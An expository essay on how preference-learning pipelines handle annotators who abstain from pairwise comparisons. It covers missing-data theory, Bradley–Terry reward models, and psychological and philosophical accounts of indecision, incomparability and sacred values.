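# Annotator abstentions as informative missing data in preference learning

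## How pairwise judgments become a reward, and what missing data means

Preference learning methods train AI systems on people's judgments about which of two outputs is better. In the most common setting, an annotator, usually a paid worker, reads a prompt and two responses from a language model and picks one. Developers collect thousands of these picks and use them to fit a reward model, which gives each response to a prompt a single score. They then train the language model to produce responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

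Annotators sometimes abstain, meaning that they see a comparison but give no preference. They may skip it, refuse it, or click an option such as "cannot compare" where the interface has one. Developers usually delete abstentions before they fit the reward model. This is harmless if the people who abstained would have chosen much as the others did on the same comparison, but otherwise it distorts the learned reward. This is most concerning on contested questions, where whether people answer may well be related to which answer they would give. Statisticians have studied the same problem, which they call missing data, for fifty years, mostly in surveys and medical trials.

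### From one comparison to a trained model

Suppose the prompt is "Should my town close its high street to cars?" Response A recommends closing it. Response B sets out the arguments without making a recommendation. A hundred annotators compare the two in a forced-choice format, where everyone must pick one, and 73 pick A.

The usual way to turn such labels into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 in a paper on chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. With r(A) and r(B) for the two scores, the model is

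P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)])).

The log-odds of choosing A equal r(A) − r(B), which is called the reward gap. A gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1 means 73% choose A, and a gap of 2 means 88% do.

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed labels most probable. In the example, the log-likelihood is 73 × log P(A over B) + 27 × log P(B over A). This is highest when P(A over B) is 0.73, so the estimated gap between the scores is log(73/27), or about 0.99. Adding five points to both scores would not change the likelihood, because comparisons identify only differences in reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

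Real datasets rarely have a hundred labels for one pair. Many have only one label per pair, so the reward model must generalise across pairs. Developers typically take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust the parameters to maximise the same log-likelihood summed over the whole dataset.

The last step changes the language model itself, called the policy. Training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty, of strength τ, for moving away from the original model. Liu and colleagues give a closed-form solution in which the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/τ). If the original model was equally likely to write A or B, a reward gap of 0.99 and a τ of 1 make A 2.7 times as likely as B, which matches the annotators' split. With τ at 0.1, the odds become about 20,000 to 1. Had the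 estimated gap been half as large, they would have been about 144 to 1. Optimisation can therefore greatly magnify an error in the reward gap. Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which fits the policy to the comparisons in one stage. It maximises the same Bradley–Terry likelihood, so deleting abstentions raises the same question.

### An early rule for "can't tell"

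The practice of deleting abstentions predates chat models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on human comparisons. Contractors watched two clips of one or two seconds each and typically answered within three to five seconds. They could choose either clip, click "tie" or click "can't tell". The researchers recorded a choice as a label with all its weight on the chosen clip, and a tie as a label with half its weight on each. They left comparisons marked "can't tell" out of the database.

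Ties and "can't tell" responses affect the reward differently. A tie adds −½ log P(A over B) − ½ log P(B over A) to the training loss. This is 0.69 when the reward gap is 0 and 1.13 when the gap is 2, so each tie pulls the two scores together. A "can't tell" adds nothing at any gap, so the other data determine the two clips' scores.

The rule was reasonable for these tasks. The instructions reserved "tie" for clips that looked about the same and "can't tell" for clips that the contractor did not understand or found hard to evaluate. In one task the contractor had to judge whether a pendulum pointed upwards, and the instructions warned of many "can't tells" where the pendulum was off the side of the screen. The cause of those abstentions is visible in the clip and has little to do with what the contractor values. The Atari contractors were also told to keep "can't tell" to a minimum. Christiano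 and colleagues do not report how many pairs they discarded, so readers cannot determine from the paper how much the rule mattered, even for these tasks.

Their system also left out many pairs automatically. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and sent the contractors the ones for which predictions from several copies of the reward model differed most. The developers know why the other comparisons are missing, because the selection depended on the clips and earlier labels, which were all recorded. An abstention, however, is the annotator's own decision and may depend on things that nobody recorded. A tie is an answer rather than missing data, and if the annotator means that the two options seem equally good to them, it indicates that the reward gap is close to zero.

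"Can't tell" is harder to interpret because the annotator may be confused, or may find that neither option is better even though the two are not equally good, which is called incomparability. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) give incomparability its own label, alongside indifference and the two directions of preference. They cite the 2017 rule as an example of a common workaround, in which the developer attributes the missing preference to the expert's irrationality and discards the sample.

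### What recent datasets do with comparisons nobody decided

There is little public information on current practice. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, writes that as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The chapter shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without one. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) says that an indifference option is uncommon in human preference datasets because it seems to convey nothing useful about the two responses. The arithmetic of the tie above suggests that it does convey something useful. Stated preferences may also be discarded. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) quotes Yuntao Bai and colleagues, who built an influential early dataset at Anthropic in 2022, as saying that they left out ties and every comparison at the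 weakest level of preference.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) has the most explicit rules among the recent datasets. It contains over 40,000 comparisons, each with three to five annotators, who choose among six strengths of preference or click "Neither response is valid". The guidelines reserve that option for pairs so bad that picking a winner would be pointless. One such click removes the whole comparison, including the preferences of up to four other annotators. There is no tie option, and annotators who consider the responses tied are instructed to lean slightly towards the shorter one, so the data records their indifference as a weak preference for brevity. Comparisons whose average label still rounds to zero stay in the public release but are not used to train the reward model. The pipeline also drops comparisons on which even the three closest annotators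 differ widely, because this suggests that the task was too subjective or that someone missed something, so a contested comparison can be missing even though every annotator gave a preference.

Wang and colleagues also tell annotators to flag certain prompts and leave them unrated, including requests for medical, legal or financial advice. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which presents the Community Alignment dataset of about 233,000 comparisons, describes a similar exclusion at an earlier stage. The dataset's developers generated the fixed prompts with an instruction to avoid politics, human rights and several other sensitive subjects, so annotators had no such prompts to skip, although they could bring up politics or religion in prompts of their own. Annotators picked one of four responses, and the instructions also mention a "reject" button for problems with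 the chat or the tooling.

OpenAI's CoVal dataset, by contrast, deliberately uses contested prompts. For *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) had about 1,000 people from 19 countries rank four responses to prompts on subjects such as universal basic income. In a follow-up study, participants could tie responses, and the researchers left tied pairs out of the win rates. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a smaller study of how chat models should use what they remember about a user, offered "about the same" as a middle option. The study removed 151 of 972 judgments but gave only one total for incomplete response pairs, failed attention checks and other abnormal behaviour, so readers can't tell whether any of the 151 came from people who looked at both responses and declined to choose.

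### The response indicator and three kinds of missing data

Statisticians work out when deletion is safe by treating whether the annotator answered as a variable. The response indicator, R, is 1 if the annotator answered and 0 if the annotator abstained. Y is the option the annotator would pick in a forced choice, and the analyst sees it only when R is 1. X is everything on record about the comparison: the prompt, the two responses and whatever is known about the annotator. The response propensity is the probability that R is 1 for a given annotator and comparison.

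In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that makes data go missing. The classification now in general use grew out of that work. It sorts missing data by what the probability of a value being missing depends on.

- **Missing completely at random.** R depends on nothing, observed or not. Say a software fault disables the answer buttons on one comparison in fifty, with no pattern to it, and annotators press "skip" to get past.
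- **Missing at random.** R depends only on what was observed. Annotators skip pairs of very long responses, for instance, but among pairs of the same length those who would have picked A skip as often as those who would have picked B.
- **Missing not at random.** R still depends on the unseen answer after the analyst has taken everything observed into account. On a prompt about assisted dying, annotators who favour the more permissive response might expect a reviewer to disapprove, and so skip more often than annotators with the same recorded traits who favour the other response.

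The second kind is harmless because maximum likelihood gives the same reward scores whether abstentions are included or deleted. An answered comparison contributes P(Y | X) × P(R = 1 | Y, X) to the likelihood, and the reward scores are in the first factor. An abstention contributes the probability of abstaining, averaged over the two possible answers and weighted by their Bradley–Terry probabilities. If answers are missing at random, the chance of abstaining is the same for both answers, so the weights cancel and the abstention's term no longer contains the reward scores. Such missing answers are ignorable, provided also that the parameters behind answering and those behind the reward are separate, so that knowing one set would reveal nothing about the other. If answers are missing not at random, the weights remain, and deleting an abstention loses some information about the scores.

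### What an analyst assumes by leaving abstentions out

A reward model fitted only to answered comparisons estimates P(Y | X, R = 1), the probability of a choice given that the annotator made one. The developer usually wants P(Y | X), the probability that annotators in general would make that choice. For a given comparison, the two are equal only if R is independent of Y given X. Otherwise, the difference between them depends on how much the answer rate differs between annotators who prefer one option and those who prefer the other.

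"Missing at random" is a weaker condition than missing purely by chance. Annotators could skip half of all medical comparisons and hardly any about recipes, and deletion would still leave the reward gaps unbiased as long as, on each medical comparison, those who would have preferred one response skipped as often as those who would have preferred the other. Skip rates by topic are therefore not enough to show whether deletion causes bias. Even a steady 10% on every topic could consist mostly of people who would have picked the same kind of response.

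Deleting unanswered comparisons under this condition is safe when the Bradley–Terry model fits the data. If the model is only an approximation, a change in the mix of answered comparisons can shift the rewards it estimates. Each subject also needs some answered comparisons. When a rule removes all medical advice, as the HelpSteer3 flags do, the reason for the missing data is fully recorded, but the reward for medical responses is still extrapolated from other subjects.

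X must also be read narrowly, as only the variables the model conditions on, even if the dataset records others. The standard reward model takes a prompt and a response as input, and Liu and colleagues point out that it implicitly treats all annotators as sharing one preference mechanism. Suppose older annotators skip more often and also lean towards response B. An analyst who includes age in the model can treat the skipped judgments as missing at random. If the reward model uses only text, the same gaps are informative, because age is related to both answering and preference but is left out of the model. To recover the choices of the whole group, the analyst must also average over everyone who saw the comparison, not just those who answered.

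Whether deleting abstentions is an error depends on the target quantity, meaning what the analysis is supposed to estimate. A developer who wants only the choices of people willing to choose can delete abstentions without assuming anything about the people who abstained, but one who wants the choices of all annotators can't. Estimating everyone's choices also requires assuming that everyone who abstained had an answer to give. Y is the response an annotator would pick if forced, and if they find the two responses incomparable, the pick may only be a result of forcing them to choose.

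## What an abstention can mean

The reason an annotator abstains affects what the abstention implies about the missing answer. Suppose a town councillor asks a chatbot whether the council should let a company mine a hill that a local community holds sacred. Response A values the hill at $40 million, compares this with $55 million in wages and taxes from the mine, and recommends approval. Response B recommends turning the company down and puts no price on the hill. Annotators might abstain because they are indifferent, find both responses unacceptable, like both, or feel torn between considerations. They might also abstain because they refuse to trade a sacred value, are unwilling to decide other people's fate, know too little, or are tired or upset.

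### Annotators who find no winner

An indifferent annotator has a reward gap of zero, but forced choices by indifferent people can lean heavily towards one option instead of splitting evenly. *Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) describes an experiment, published by Paul Slovic in 1975, in which people saw two gift packages, each containing cash and a coupon book, with one amount left blank. Participants filled in the amount that would make the packages equally attractive. A week later they had to choose between the two, and 88% took the package that was better on the component they considered more important. On the mining pair, indifferent annotators who care more about practical detail than about tone might therefore nearly all pick A.

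Many people who decline to choose are not indifferent. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, given each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependants. One group of 60 people had to choose on all 15 questions, while a second group of 62 could also answer that they would flip a coin. In the first group, 83% of votes went to the more popular patient. In the second group, the figure was 89% if coin flips were dropped and 77% if each counted as half a vote for each patient. Dropping the coin flips therefore overstated the majority, and counting them as ties understated it. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the coin-flippers would have chosen the more popular patient about 71% of the time when forced to choose.

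An annotator may also find both responses unacceptable, perhaps because A is callous and B gives the councillor no help with the budget. This implies that both scores are low but gives no information about the gap between them. The Bradley–Terry model identifies only differences between scores, so it can't show that both responses are bad unless annotators also compare them with a better response to the same prompt. Finding both responses unacceptable may be a common reason for abstaining. In a small experiment, Su (2023) found that people put off choosing more often when the options were similar and when they were poor overall, and that the options' average value was the stronger predictor.

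Annotators can also abstain because they like both responses. McElfresh and colleagues cite research in which people often avoided choosing between two options they valued highly, as a way to manage negative emotions. In such cases both scores are presumably high, but the abstention doesn't indicate which is higher.

Psychologists have studied conflict between considerations more than any other reason for abstaining. If response A does more for employment and response B shows more respect for the community, an annotator who cares about both may feel torn. Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *Choice under Conflict*, proposed that people put off decisions more often when each option is better in some respect. In one experiment, described by Shafir and colleagues, participants could choose between two gambles or pay $1 to add another, drawn at random from a list they had already seen. Some participants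 saw a 65% chance of $15 and a 30% chance of $35, neither plainly better. Others saw the same 65% chance of $15 and a 65% chance of $14. A parallel version used student apartments that differed in rent and distance from campus. On average, people asked for another option 64% of the time when the options conflicted and 40% of the time when one was plainly better. Someone who maximised value would not have searched more under conflict, because the best option in the easy pair was also available in the difficult one.

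In another experiment, students imagined passing a shop with a one-day sale. When the only offer was a Sony CD player at $99, 34% said they would wait. Adding a superior Aiwa player at $169 raised this to 46%, but adding an inferior Aiwa at $105 lowered it to 24%. A shopper might wait to learn more about the market, so Tversky and Shafir also ran a version with real prizes and no option to wait. When students could exchange $1.50 for a metal pen, 75% did, but only 47% made any exchange when they could choose between the metal pen and a pair of plastic pens. Dhar (1997) attributed such behaviour to people's uncertainty about their own preferences. In Dhar's experiments, the difference in attractiveness between options had less effect on deferral after participants had practised making trade-offs in money.

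These findings may not be reliable, because 40 later large replications of this line of work, with 26,703 participants in total, cast doubt on the link between conflict and deferral. Some annotators surely abstain because they feel torn, but a high skip rate isn't good evidence of conflict. When conflict is the reason, the annotator may have a weak preference in either direction or no preference at all.

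### Refusing to put a price on the hill

Some annotators may abstain because they object to the trade-off itself. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having infinite or transcendental significance, which rules out weighing it against ordinary goods. Fiske and Tetlock, in *Taboo Trade-offs*, observe that people find it morally offensive, not just difficult, to put a monetary value on their children or on acts of friendship.

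In the first of two experiments on such trade-offs, Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 students from campus political groups and identified 90 with consistent libertarian, conservative, liberal or Marxist views. The students judged five routine trades, such as buying a house or a lawyer's services, and nine taboo trades, such as selling votes, body organs or adoption rights for orphans. Their ratings, combined into an index of moral outrage, averaged 4.48 for the taboo trades and 2.68 for the routine ones. Libertarians hardly reacted to either kind. The questionnaire also asked students whether they would want to end a conversation in which someone asked for their views on such a trade, which is the closest the experiment came to measuring abstention.

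In the second experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director. In the taboo version, the director could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or on other hospital needs. In the tragic version, there was one liver and two equally sick boys. The story also varied what the director chose and whether he decided quickly or after long thought. In the taboo version, outrage averaged 5.41 if he kept the money for the hospital and 2.45 if he saved Johnny. In the tragic version, it averaged 3.72 if he saved Johnny and 3.81 if he saved the other boy. Long deliberation increased outrage from 3.23 to 4.48 in the taboo version, but reduced it from 4.37 to 3.18 in the tragic one.

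Participants in the taboo version clearly preferred that the director save the child. Annotators who hold the hill sacred would probably also pick B if they had to choose. If many of them abstain, their answers are missing not at random, and deleting the abstentions makes A look more popular than it is. But if both responses priced the hill, one at $40 million and the other at $80 million, an abstention would not indicate which response the annotator preferred. The same is true when two sacred values conflict, since participants were about equally outraged whichever boy the director saved.

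These experiments measured how people judge someone else's trade-off, and no one could decline a comparison, so they don't show why an annotator who favours B would abstain instead of clicking B. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, offer a possible explanation. They call values that people resist trading off "protected values", and theorise that these express absolute rules about actions rather than their consequences. In one of their tests, which Lim and Baron describe, the question was whether it would be wrong to buy the last share on offer in a company that does something the participant objects to. If the participant didn't buy it, someone else would, and the purchase would not affect the price. People with protected values tended to treat their own role as important even when it made no difference to the outcome. An annotator who thinks this way might refuse to rank a response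 that puts a price on the hill, even though another annotator will rank it anyway.

Baron and Spranca's theory also predicts that the amount at stake matters little, so raising the estimate from $40 million to $400 million might not persuade such annotators. In 1996 Lim and Baron gave questionnaires to students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States and found the predicted properties in all three countries. Their results did not suggest that students were posturing or that protected values were simply strong feelings.

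### Reasons that lie outside the two responses

An annotator may have a clear opinion about the mine but think the decision belongs to the people who live beside the hill. McElfresh and colleagues cite research in moral psychology in which people said they did not want to "play god" and preferred someone else to take responsibility. High stakes may also lead people to abstain. *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* summarises seven experiments in which people deferred important decisions more than unimportant ones, even when deferring cost money and brought no material benefit. The effect did not depend on how much the options conflicted, but it disappeared when one option was clearly dominant. Grave questions may therefore produce many abstentions from people who lean towards A, towards B, or neither way.

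When annotators abstain because they think the decision is not theirs to make, filling in their answers raises an ethical question as well as a statistical one. An analyst might be able to predict their preferences accurately from their other answers. But they chose not to have a say, as a voter might deliberately leave one line of a ballot blank, and filling in an answer overrides that choice.

Abstaining for lack of knowledge is different because the annotator might be glad to answer if they had more information. If someone can't judge whether $40 million is a sensible estimate, the unseen answer could be the one they would give if forced to choose now or the one they would give after learning how economists value such sites. These could easily differ, and a developer who wants an accurate chatbot presumably cares about the informed answer, but a forced choice would produce the uninformed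 one.

An interface may record the same click whether an annotator skips a comparison from fatigue or from distress. Fatigue is often the least troubling reason. If annotators skip more comparisons late in a shift, and fatigue equally affects those who favour response A and those who favour response B, the missing answers are missing at random. Distress is more likely to be related to preference. An annotator whose own community lost a sacred place to a mine may stop reading halfway through response A, and would probably have preferred B.

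### When the preference is hidden

These reasons raise the question of whether an abstaining annotator has a preference at all. One view is that the annotator has a preference but is concealing it or has not yet worked it out. The answer is then missing in the ordinary sense, and a better question or a good statistical model could in principle recover it.

Evidence that people's refusals are less firm than they sound supports this view. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) describes interviews in which 50 students heard a list of 13 actions, such as felling an old-growth forest. On average, students said that 57% of the actions were unacceptable however great the benefits. When asked to think of benefits that would justify each action they had ruled out, they managed it for 53% of them, but withdrew only about 10% of their refusals. In a later online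 experiment, some participants looked for such counterexamples on half of the items. The share of absolute refusals fell from 48% to 34% on those items and barely changed on the other half.

Baron and Leshner also asked 52 people to imagine being the US president and choosing between cuts to programmes. When both programmes involved protected values, participants gave one of them priority in 53% of cases, about as often as they did with unprotected values (57%). They said in only 7% of cases that either cut would be morally wrong. Tetlock (2003) similarly reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as routine, or as a tragic choice between two sacred values.

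It is hard to tell, though, whether such probing uncovers an existing preference or creates a new one. Baron and Leshner think people construct values through reflection, much as they form concepts. A student who decides during an interview that a cure for malaria would justify felling a forest may never have had a view on it before. Most of the original refusals also held when challenged, so the experiments don't show that everyone would accept a trade-off for a large enough benefit. Similarly, the coin-flippers in the kidney study would probably have tended to choose the more popular patient if forced, but they might have worked out that answer on the spot from the patients' ages and drinking habits.

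### When there is no preference to find

Economists usually assume that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options a person either prefers one or is indifferent. Drago and colleagues note that even John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who set out axioms for modern utility theory in the 1940s, questioned this assumption. In 1962 Robert Aumann developed a version of the theory without it. According to Drago and colleagues, Aumann argued that forcing a decision on someone who cannot choose violates their rationality.

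Without completeness, a single score may not be enough to describe what someone values. Suppose an annotator scores responses on economic benefit and respect for the community, and considers one response better overall only if it is at least as good on both and better on one. If A scores 8 and 2 and B scores 3 and 9, neither meets this condition, so the annotator has no overall preference. The analyst could produce a preference by taking a weighted average of the scores. Equal weights favour B by 6 to 5, and doubling the weight on economic benefit favours A by 6 to 5. But if the annotator has no such weights in mind, neither result describes that person's preference.

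This is different from indifference, and Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok showed in 2006 how to tell the two apart from a person's choices. If someone is indifferent between two options, both compare in the same way with every other option. Philosophers use a related test, which makes one option slightly better. Suppose someone corrects a minor error in response A. An annotator who was indifferent between A and B should now prefer the corrected A, because even a tiny improvement breaks an exact tie. If the annotator still can't choose, they did not regard A and B as equally good.

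The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides "better", "worse" and "equally good". Her example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, but they are not equal, because a slightly more creative Mozart would still not be clearly more creative than Michelangelo. Yet Mozart is clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor. Chang imagines a series of sculptors from the bad one up to Michelangelo, each only slightly better than the last. It would be odd if one of these small steps made comparison with Mozart impossible, so she concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable and on a par. Critics reply that such cases may only reflect vagueness about what counts as more creative.

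People can easily confuse parity with a close call. McElfresh and colleagues mention Chang's work when discussing people who can't choose because the options differ too little. But in Chang's example, the difference between Mozart and Michelangelo is large, and small improvements don't settle the comparison. Drago and colleagues' incomparability label covers every case that is neither a preference nor indifference, so it would include parity as well as options that can't be compared at all.

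In 1986, Joseph Raz gave another reason for incomparability, which philosophers call constitutive incommensurability. Refusing to put a price on a friendship is part of being a friend, so seriously working out how much money would compensate for losing a friend already damages the friendship. Tetlock and colleagues summarise the idea as "To compare is to destroy". Refusing to price the hill may likewise be part of what it means for members of the community to hold it sacred.

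On Raz's view, someone who is insulted by an offer of $10,000 to avoid a friend for a year, and who would turn down any larger offer, is refusing a kind of exchange, not reporting a very high price. The same person may still take a better-paid job in another city and see that friend once a year, so their choices don't fit a scale on which friendship has infinite value. This distinction matters for the reward model even if everyone who holds the hill sacred would pick B in a forced choice, because the model treats that pick as evidence of a finite reward gap, as if some improvement in A's other qualities could make up for pricing the hill.

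### Answers made up on the spot

A third possibility is that the annotator has no settled attitude and would construct an answer if pressed. Survey researchers have documented this since at least 1964, when Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave almost unrelated answers. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same thing happens in preference data.

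They place annotators' responses in four categories. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference and wants only to complete the task. A constructed preference is a judgment someone builds from whatever seems relevant at the time, and it may change with the context. A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the procedure, such as a confusing task, so the developer learns nothing about values from it. A genuine preference reflects a real attitude, which may still be weak.

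Ghafouri and colleagues propose distinguishing them by checking whether people answer consistently. A developer can repeat an item in a later session, reword it, change the order of presentation, or ask about the same value through several different items. Answers that change when the same item is repeated suggest a non-attitude, whereas answers that change with the wording suggest a constructed preference. These checks don't detect when annotators consistently interpret a term in different ways. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive", both will pass every check.

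Ghafouri and colleagues applied the approach to two existing datasets of ratings on 100-point scales. In PRISM, the same annotator had rated two very similar prompt-response pairs in 683 cases, and in 136 of these (20%) the ratings differed by at least 15 points. In 44 of the 136, the prompt, response and model were identical. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. In PluriHarms, where annotators rate how harmful prompts are, 17% of ratings on pairs with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points.

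The 25 non-attitudes make up 57% of a small set of answers already found to be inconsistent, so this figure does not estimate how common non-attitudes are in preference data generally. The classification also depended partly on content. The researchers treat a routine greeting as offering no basis for a preference, which helps explain why every inconsistency on generic content was classified as a non-attitude. On value-laden content, most inconsistencies were classified as constructed preferences. This suggests that annotators who would answer the mining question inconsistently have relevant considerations but have not settled how to weigh them. People may also use a 100-point scale erratically while still choosing reliably between two responses, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a pairwise comparison can be a more direct task.

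Constructed answers may not cancel out across annotators. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on average, and excluding highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale might explain some of this, because random answers to prompts that most people rate near 100 can only lower the average. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

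All of these ratings came from people who answered, but a forced choice may collect the same kind of answer from people who would otherwise have skipped. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option greatly changed the distribution of answers. They also accept that a constructed preference can be useful. If someone would choose A in 75% of contexts, a model can learn that weak preference. But one forced pick samples only one context, and the 75% is undefined until the developer specifies which contexts count.

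### Missing answers and undefined ones

Donald Rubin, whose work underlies the classification of missing data, drew a useful distinction between missing and undefined outcomes in medical trials. Suppose a trial measures patients' quality of life after one year. If a patient has moved away and nobody recorded their quality of life, it is missing, and a statistician can reasonably estimate it from similar patients. Quality of life is undefined for a patient who has died, and an estimate would instead describe how well the patient would be living if alive.

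Leaving out the dead can make a harmless treatment look harmful. If the treatment keeps very sick patients alive, the survivors in the treated group may have a lower average quality of life than those in the control group. Rubin proposed comparing the treatments only among patients who would survive under either one, because both outcomes are defined for them. Identifying these patients requires assumptions, since nobody observes the same person under both treatments. Alternatively, researchers could give death a score of zero, which defines the outcome for everyone but requires a judgment about how bad death is.

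Imputing a preference to an annotator who abstains makes sense only if the annotator has one. An annotator with a hidden preference is like a patient who moved away, because in both cases a value exists but wasn't recorded. If the annotator has no preference, perhaps because the options are on a par, the answer is undefined. Filling in A or B would then invent a preference, and splitting the vote would wrongly mark the annotator as indifferent. Someone with no settled attitude would still give a definite answer if forced to choose, but an analyst who imputed that answer would be estimating the effect of the question format, not a preference that existed before the question.

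How much this matters depends on the quantity being estimated. Suppose 100 annotators see the mining pair, and 48 pick A, 32 pick B and 20 abstain. The table shows four quantities that a developer might want, with invented figures for what the abstainers would do.

| Target quantity | Result | What the developer must know or assume |
|---|---|---|
| Choices of those willing to choose | 60% for A | Nothing about the 20 who abstained |
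| Preferences of everyone, if all have one | 52% for A | That all 20 have hidden preferences, 16 of them for B |
| Forced choices of everyone | 53% for A with one order of responses, 61% with the other | Which format to use, and how the 20 would answer in it |
| Preferences of everyone, with "none" as a possible answer | 48% for A, 32% for B, 20% for neither | That the 20 really have no preference |

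Deleting the abstentions gives the first figure, which is also correct for people who have a preference if none of the 20 who abstained have one. A developer who wants to predict clicks can legitimately use the forced-choice figure, which can be measured even for people with no prior preference. But that figure is specific to one interface, and a developer who treats it as a measure of everyone's values assumes that the interface did not help create the answers.

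### The system still has to respond

A developer might reply that these distinctions make no practical difference because the chatbot must answer the councillor's question. The developer is right that the system needs some way to decide. Leaving the pair out of training doesn't keep the system neutral, because the reward model will still score A and B by generalising from other comparisons, and optimisation will favour the one with the higher score.

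Annotators who abstain don't necessarily prefer one of the responses. A hospital director with one liver and two equally sick boys has to give it to one of them, but this doesn't make it better to save that boy. The director could decide by flipping a coin, without preferring either boy, and McElfresh and colleagues note that many philosophers accept coin flips as a reasonable way to resolve dilemmas between equal alternatives.

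A developer can check whether a forced choice reflects a preference by showing the annotator the same two responses in the opposite order. If the annotator picks B the first time and A the second, the first choice probably didn't express a preference. Picking the same response both times is better evidence of a preference, but not proof. Slovic's participants chose systematically between packages they had made equally attractive themselves, so a stable pick may reflect a stable way of breaking ties.

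Some economists and philosophers argue that anyone who has to make a series of decisions needs complete preferences. Suppose a person prefers a corrected version of A to the original, but has no preference between B and either version. That person might swap the corrected A for B, then B for the original A, and end up worse off. This argument is about what preferences a rational agent should have, so it would not show that annotators already have complete preferences. The person can also avoid the loss without ranking A against B, by never accepting an option that is worse than one already given up.

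The chatbot could also give a third response that explains what the $40 million estimate leaves out and advises the councillor to consult the community before deciding. Annotators who rejected both responses, or who thought the decision belonged to the community, might well have preferred this. If the developer can use only A or B, it needs a rule for choosing between them, such as following the majority of those who chose or giving priority to the people who would lose the hill. The developer has to defend that rule on its merits, because the abstaining annotators endorsed neither response.

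## When leaving out abstentions changes the learned reward

Suppose everyone who abstains would pick a response if forced to, and the developer wants to know what all annotators would pick. Deleting the abstentions may then leave the reward gap between two responses correct, exaggerate it, shrink it or reverse its sign, depending on who abstains and on which comparisons. The numbers in the examples below are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

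For a single pair of responses, one formula gives the size of the error. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that a Bradley–Terry model recovers the odds between the two answers among the recorded comparisons, provided the model can fit them. The data contain a choice of A only when an annotator both prefers A and answers, so

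odds in the data = true odds × (answer rate of those who prefer A ÷ answer rate of those who prefer B).

The learned reward gap between A and B, in log-odds, equals the true gap plus the log of the ratio of answer rates (the rate among annotators who prefer A divided by the rate among those who prefer B). Suppose annotators are evenly split, but 90% of those who prefer A answer and only 60% of those who prefer B do. The ratio is 1.5, so the learned gap is 0.41 instead of 0, and A appears to have 60% support. Answer rates of 9% and 6% would cause the same error with far more abstentions. When almost everyone answers, the ratio is usually close to 1, so the error is small.

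### When abstaining is just another option

Deletion is harmless if an annotator treats abstaining as a third option in a softmax model. In such a model every option has a positive weight, and the annotator picks it with probability equal to its weight divided by the total. The weight of response A is its strength, α_A = exp(r(A)), so strengths of 3 and 1 correspond to a reward gap of log 3, or 1.10. If abstaining has weight w, then

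P(A) = α_A / (α_A + α_B + w) and P(B) = α_B / (α_A + α_B + w).

Dividing the probability of picking A by the probability of picking B cancels the denominator and leaves α_A / α_B, whatever the value of w. With strengths of 3 and 1 and no way to abstain, the annotator picks A 75% of the time. If abstaining has a weight of w = 4, the annotator picks A three times in eight, picks B once and abstains four times, so the odds between A and B are still 3 to 1.

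The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the softmax formula in 1959 from the requirement that the odds between two options should not depend on what else is available. In 1970 the statistician R. R. Davidson used the same requirement to add ties to the Bradley–Terry model. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, give the three outcomes in this form:

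P(A) : P(B) : P(tie) = α_A : α_B : δ√(α_A α_B).

In Davidson's model, the parameter δ sets how common ties are, and the algebra is the same if the third outcome is an abstention. With δ at 1 and strengths of 3 for A and 1 for B, the weights for A, B and abstaining are 3, 1 and 1.73, so the annotator picks A 52% of the time, picks B 17% of the time and abstains 30% of the time. A still wins 75% of the comparisons that the annotator answers. Abstentions become more common as the two responses get closer in strength. A third of comparisons between equally strong responses end in abstention, but only 12% do when the strengths are 50 and 1.

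In this model the probability of abstaining depends on the reward gap, which the developer wants to estimate. Deleting abstentions can therefore discard information, but it does not bias the estimate, because an annotator who would have picked A on a given pair is no more likely to abstain than one who would have picked B. If many pairs share the same δ, a pair with few abstentions probably has a large gap in one direction or the other, and a developer who deletes abstentions can't use this information. With only one pair and an unknown δ, deletion loses nothing, because the abstention rate serves only to estimate δ.

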